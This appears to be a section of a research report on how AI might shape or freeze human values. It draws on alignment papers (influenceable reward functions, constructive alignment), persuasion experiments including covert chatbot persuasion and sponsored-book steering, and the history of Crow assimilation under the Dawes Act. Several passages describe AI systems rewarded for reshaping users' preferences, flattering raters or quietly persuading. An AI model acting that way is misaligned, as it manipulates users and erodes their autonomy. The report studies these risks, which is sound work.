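Edelman complained in his interview that an earlier version of Claude's constitution relied on words such as "helpful" and "harmless" without defining them. Anthropic says in *Claude's new constitution* (2026) that the new text explains the company's intentions and the reasons behind them. That answers part of his complaint, since a model that knows the reason for a rule can use it to judge new cases. The new text also uses words such as "virtue" and "wisdom", because Anthropic expects Claude to reason with human concepts by default. If those concepts become obsolete,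 some of the constitution's words could too, and Anthropic would have to rewrite it.

OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec. The versions from late 2025 say humanity should control how people use AI and how its behaviour is shaped. They rule out using OpenAI's models to undermine human autonomy or erode participation in civic life. By default, the assistant should present different points of view fairly and not steer users towards its own agenda. Developers and users can change many of the defaults. The Spec comes nearest to protecting people's ability to revise their own values, though it says much less than Edelman and colleagues would like about how groups revise theirs.

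Both companies write mainly for a model that talks to one person or works for one customer. That suits someone rethinking her career, but people revise a concept like honour together. A Crow veteran could ask Claude or ChatGPT whether his service amounted to counting coups and get a thoughtful reply, but he would still have to tell the elders at home what he had done.

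## Can AI help people's values change without choosing for them?

A Crow veteran who discussed his war service with Claude might come away with a slightly different idea of what a coup is. If he passed that idea on to other Crow, and later models learned from what they wrote, those models would be learning a value that AI had helped form. The aim of alignment is circular because an aligned system should follow people's values, but AI is changing what people read, whom they talk to and what work they do, all of which help form those values.

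People's approval of an AI system is less useful as evidence when the system can change what they approve of. It can win approval by serving people well or by making them easier to please. Refusing to discuss values doesn't solve this problem, because a system that took over a translator's work would change what she cares about even if it never mentioned values.

### Which version of a person should decide?

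Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, put the problem in mathematical form. In the standard model of an AI agent, a single reward function scores every action. Carroll and colleagues add a variable θ for the person's "cognitive state", meaning anything that affects how she judges things, such as her preferences, beliefs and mood. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ. When the AI takes action a, the world may move from state s to s′ and the person from θ to θ′, with probability

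T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

The same action can therefore get different scores from different versions of the same person.

In one of their examples, Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch. Her AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out or leave her alone. Tired Diana scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. A nudge makes her energetic. Energetic Diana scores a nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100, including at times when she is tired. If the trainer then leaves her alone, she becomes tired again. The table adds up the scores over three days.

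| Whose values judge each day | Nudge every day | Never nudge |
|---|---|---|
| Diana's at the start | −300 | 30 |
| Diana's on that day | 100 | 30 |
| Diana's at the end | 300 | 30 |

The trainer should leave Diana alone according to her initial values, but nudge her according to her current or final values. Over two days instead of three, her current values would favour leaving her alone, by 20 to 0, while her final values would still favour nudging. The answer therefore depends on which set of her values is used and how far ahead the trainer plans.

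Carroll and colleagues then use the same scores for Bob, whose AI can show him conspiracy theories, which he would hate now but love once he had become a conspiracy theorist. Many people would let the trainer nudge Diana, but hardly anyone would let the AI convert Bob. Because the two cases are mathematically identical, no rule based only on the scores can treat them differently.

Current methods already favour one version of the person over another, usually without anyone choosing which. Recommender systems that learn from clicks come closest to using current values, and if they plan far enough ahead, they can be rewarded for changing what people click on. Chatbot training often relies on raters who compare answers after reading them, which comes closest to using final values and so can reward flattery.

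Serving a person's initial values also causes problems, though it looks safer. If Bob already believed conspiracy theories when the AI learned his values, it would keep showing them to him and steer him back if he began to doubt them. Another character, Derek, longs to be a poet but would hate the life. An AI that served his initial ambition would push him to become a poet and keep him in that life even though it made him miserable.

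Carroll and colleagues compare eight definitions of alignment and find that each either rewards influence people may not want or forbids so much that the AI is hardly any use. One uses the values a person would have developed without the AI, and another forbids the AI to alter how those values develop. Under a third, the AI plans only one step ahead, which still allows clickbait. A fourth treats one set of values as correct, as Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition does, but someone has to choose that set. The most cautious definition allows only behaviour that every version of the person would consider at least as good as the AI doing nothing, which for both Diana and Bob means the AI must do nothing.

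They remain cautiously optimistic, since people help one another acceptably without a theory of whose values count. But the cautious definition has a further weakness, because giving each version of a person a veto protects a value only while outcomes still differ on it. Once the concept of a coup had lapsed, an agent that valued only coups would have scored every policy on the reservation at zero, so it would have had no grounds to object to any of them.

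### Assistants that hold people back

Later work has examined the opposite danger, that AI keeps people's values from changing when they need to. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, simulated 1,000 people, each with a personal assistant. A person's values V move towards E, the values that would serve them best in current conditions. They also move towards M, the assistant's picture of the person, which is always a little out of date. For one person with no neighbours, the rates of change are:

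dV/dt = α(M − V) + w(E − V)

dM/dt = λ(V − M)

Here α is how strongly the assistant pulls the person towards its picture, w is how fast the person learns from experience, and λ is how fast the assistant updates. If conditions change at a steady speed v, the person ends up trailing behind them by a constant distance:

lag = v(α + λ) / (λw)

With the default settings (α = 0.1, λ = 0.1, w = 0.05), the assistant's pull doubles the lag from 20v to 40v. If the assistant updated five times as fast, the lag would be 24v. Most of the harm in this model therefore comes from assistants with outdated pictures of their users. In a simulation of a sudden, extreme change, people under a weak pull recovered quickly, but those under a strong pull stayed stuck and kept using their assistants, which still agreed with them.

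The model assumes that each set of conditions has a best set of values and that people do well to adopt it. Officials on the Crow reservation in 1890 would have agreed, and would have said that the Crow should give up being Crow and adopt the values of farmers. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that resisting a social change can be morally necessary. In that case, an assistant that is slow to adapt to new values might help people resist.

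Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, build on Carroll's model by limiting how an AI may change people. Their proposal has five constraints. A system should not set people's short-term wants against their deeper commitments, lead them somewhere they would later regret, or make their factual beliefs less accurate. When it is unsure what they want, it should favour keeping their options open. The fifth constraint caps influence directly. It measures the distance Δ between a person's expected preferences with the AI and under some baseline, and limits both the change at any one time and the total:

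Δ(t) ≤ δ_max and Σ Δ(t) ≤ B

The cap can only be as reliable as its baseline. Kanwal and Tran suggest using a human tutor as the baseline for a teaching system. But when AI has changed the whole economy, nobody can observe what a young accountant would have come to value without AI. Kanwal and Tran call their framework a sketch and leave the limits for others to set.

Engineers would also have to tell a change of mind from a slip. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. They analysed the answers of 404 people who completed at least three sessions. Each session had 60 pairs of patients, with six of the pairs repeated twice. On average, people changed their answer to the same pair 6 to 20 percent of the time, and more often when the choice was hard. Some seemed to settle on a simpler rule over time,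 while others seemed to answer partly at random. Perhaps a system should follow the first kind of change and ignore the second, but the choices alone aren't enough to distinguish them.

### Legitimate and illegitimate change

*Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, by the researcher Nora Ammann, argues that AI systems should neither cause value change illegitimately nor prevent legitimate change. Whether a change is legitimate, in her sense, depends on how it comes about, not on whether the new values are good.

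Ammann illustrates the difference between legitimate and illegitimate value change with three people who come to love jazz. Daniel suspects that he is missing something, so he spend weeks listening closely and going to concerts, and he could stop whenever he liked. Elsa joins a cult that reveres jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. Finley watches one jazz video after another because a recommender system keeps offering them. Ammann considers Daniel's change legitimate and Elsa's illegitimate. Finley's is in between, because nobody forced him, but he never set out to like jazz and the system was serving a company's interests. She provisionally judges a change by how far people direct it themselves and whether they can slow, redirect or stop it.

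This distinguishes Diana's case from Bob's. If Diana hired the trainer knowing she would sometimes resent it, and she can dismiss it, she is directing the change, whereas Bob never asked to become a conspiracy theorist.

The test works less well for changes that nobody can stop halfway, such as becoming a parent. The philosopher L. A. Paul has argued that people can't know beforehand what parenthood will be like for them, and they can't undo it afterwards. Yet few would call a parent's new values illegitimate. A legitimate change can also go badly, as the Urapmin's freely chosen conversion did.

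The change in the Crow's values fails the test as a whole, because the government kept them from hunting and fighting as they had. But part of it passes, because the elders interpreted Plenty Coups's dream in public, and later elders decided which new deeds deserved honour. An AI system on the reservation could not have made the whole change legitimate, but it could have left those decisions to the Crow, which officials at the time were unwilling to do.

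### Reformers who thought they were helping

In 1887 Congress passed the General Allotment Act, known as the Dawes Act after Senator Henry Dawes of Massachusetts. The National Library of Medicine's *1887* describes how the law broke up reservations into private plots, usually of 160, 80 or 40 acres, and offered the remaining land for sale as surplus. The law reflected a common belief that Indians should be "civilized" by giving up communal life for private property. A Macmillan textbook quotes Dawes as saying that selfishness was "at the bottom of civilization".

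According to Perlego's *Dawes Act*, many supporters wanted to protect Indians from losing more land, while others wanted to speed up the loss. *Dawes General Allotment Act* says the law came mainly from eastern reformers but also suited western settlers who wanted land. Tribes resisted, and the government pressed them to accept. By 1934 the government had allotted 118 of 213 reservations.

Indian landholdings fell from 138 million acres in 1887 to 52 million in 1934, according to EBSCO, though FEMA's *Allotment and Attempted Assimilation Period (1871-1928)* gives 48 million for 1934. The government had declared 60 million of the lost acres "excess land". Indians also sold or leased the private plots they had received, sometimes after intimidation or fraud. The reformers had hoped to turn Indians into farmers, but Indian farming declined.

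The government used some of the money from surplus land to set up schools. Nebraska Studies' *Indian Land under the Dawes Act of 1887* describes them as meant to complete the process of assimilation. Richard Henry Pratt, an army officer, had already founded the best-known boarding school at Carlisle, Pennsylvania, in 1879. Staff there cut the children's hair and punished them for speaking their own languages. Pratt summed up his aim as "Kill the Indian in him, and save the man," and thought he was rescuing the children.

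Under Carroll's account of final values, a school like Carlisle could have counted as a success whenever a graduate said he was glad to have gone. But such a school fails Charles Taylor's condition that outside help should support a project the group has already taken up.

An AI system could repeat several of the reformers' mistakes. It might apply one idea of a good life to everyone, especially if it learned mostly from text written in a few rich countries. Its developers might measure success in their own terms, such as how often people use it, much as officials could count allotted acres. And sincere people may build it for companies that profit from its influence, which is one reason advocates of full-stack alignment want to reform institutions along with AI.

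The biggest difference is that officials could coerce parents by withholding rations if they kept their children at home, whereas most people can stop using a chatbot. This protection weakens if employers, schools and government offices require people to use one. An AI system can also explain itself in a person's own language, and its developers can correct a mistake within weeks, while Congress took 47 years to end allotment.

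AI influence may be harder to resist in one respect. The Crow knew which senator had introduced the bill to open their land, and they sent people to Washington to defeat it. Someone whose ambitions shift a little after each of a thousand helpful conversations has no single proposal to oppose.

### How much AI changes people's minds

AI systems can persuade people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100 before and after talking to an AI or a human persuader. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The debaters moved people's ratings 8.3 points more than a chat about something else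 did, and the AI models moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much information it could supply. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited an AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI that had beaten them.

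AI can also change what people do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), people were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition after a persuasive AI conversation than after a neutral one. Across models and strategies, the effects on attitudes and on behaviour were uncorrelated, so a company that checked only whether its chatbot changed users' opinions could miss its effect on what they did. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) tested book shopping with about 400 people in each of five conditions. In the least persuasive condition, 22 percent of people picked a sponsored book, compared with the 20 percent expected from random choice. In the most persuasive condition, 61 percent did.

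In all these studies, researchers set up the persuasive conversation. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion while people used a chatbot for their own purposes. The researchers built the chatbot, let people get used to it for four weeks, and then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to different versions for eight weeks. One version quietly argued against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally. A comparison group used an ordinary version and then had a single openly persuasive conversation.

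Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes toward basic income by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation moved them by 0.36. In a vote on a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month, these effects would be shifts of about 1 and 21 percentage points. The hidden version had few chances to persuade. Even after the researchers added prompts about economic topics, 40 percent of its users never saw basic income mentioned.

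This is good news about secret political campaigns, but it may not apply to the values in this report. People seldom ask a chatbot about basic income, but they may often ask what to do about a job, a parent or a marriage, so a system could have many chances to affect how they think about work or duty. None of these experiments tested whether people came to use a concept differently, a change that could take years.

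Writing aids can influence people even when they aren't designed to persuade. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2025), Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha had 118 people from India and the United States write about subjects such as food and festivals, with or without AI suggestions. The suggestions made the two groups' writing more alike, mainly because the Indians wrote more like the Americans. Yet the suggestions saved the Indians less time than they saved the Americans.

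Thick concepts depend on people describing particular cases in particular words, and an assistant that always offers the more common phrase gives them less practice at this. A short experiment can't show, however, that the Indian writers thought differently about their festivals afterwards. Kanwal and Tran cite related evidence that AI tools can improve each person's creative work while making the group's work less varied. Each writer may have good reason to accept the suggestion, even if all of them would regret the combined effect.

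### Time to adapt

People facing AI may have less time for their values to change than the Crow or the Seneca did. The Crow had about thirty years between the end of the buffalo and the First World War, and Handsome Lake preached to the Seneca for sixteen.

A faster change is harder to adapt to, even if it ends in the same place. People have to try a new way of living, see how it turns out for the first few who take it up, and argue about whether to honour them. Some of this takes as long as a child takes to grow up. In the simulation by Tomašev and colleagues, how far people lag behind a change is proportional to its speed, v, so halving the speed halves the lag.

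This gives people who care about cultural adaptation a reason to support slowing AI down, though most proposals to do so have had other aims. In March 2023, for example, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from technology, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The pause was meant to allow time for work on safety and regulation, and six months is very little time for a society to change what it honours.

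A pause in training also wouldn't stop employers from adopting existing models. To give a profession time to adapt, a government would have to slow the use of AI in that profession. But people can't work out how to live with something they have never encountered. The Seneca tried the plough on parts of one field before adopting it. Introducing AI in some schools or offices first, while others wait and watch, would probably teach people more than a pause for everyone.

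Delay also does harm. About 60 million people die each year. If AI could prevent one in a hundred of those deaths, a one-year delay would mean 600,000 more deaths, and few people would accept that to give accountants time to get used to a new idea of merit. People would also have to do dull or dangerous jobs for longer. Whoever controlled the pace would have power over everyone else's future, as the officials who ran the reservations had over the people living there.

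Governments could reduce the harm done by delay by slowing only some uses of AI. There is little cultural reason to hold back a new cancer drug, which threatens few of the concepts people live by, but an AI that replaces teachers threatens many of them. Such rules would have to cover how people use a model, because the same model may be able to both develop drugs and teach.

Slowing down would help only people who were free to decide how to use the time. The Crow used their decades for councils, courts and ceremonies, on land they had managed to keep. Children at the Carlisle Indian School also had years, but the staff decided how they used them.
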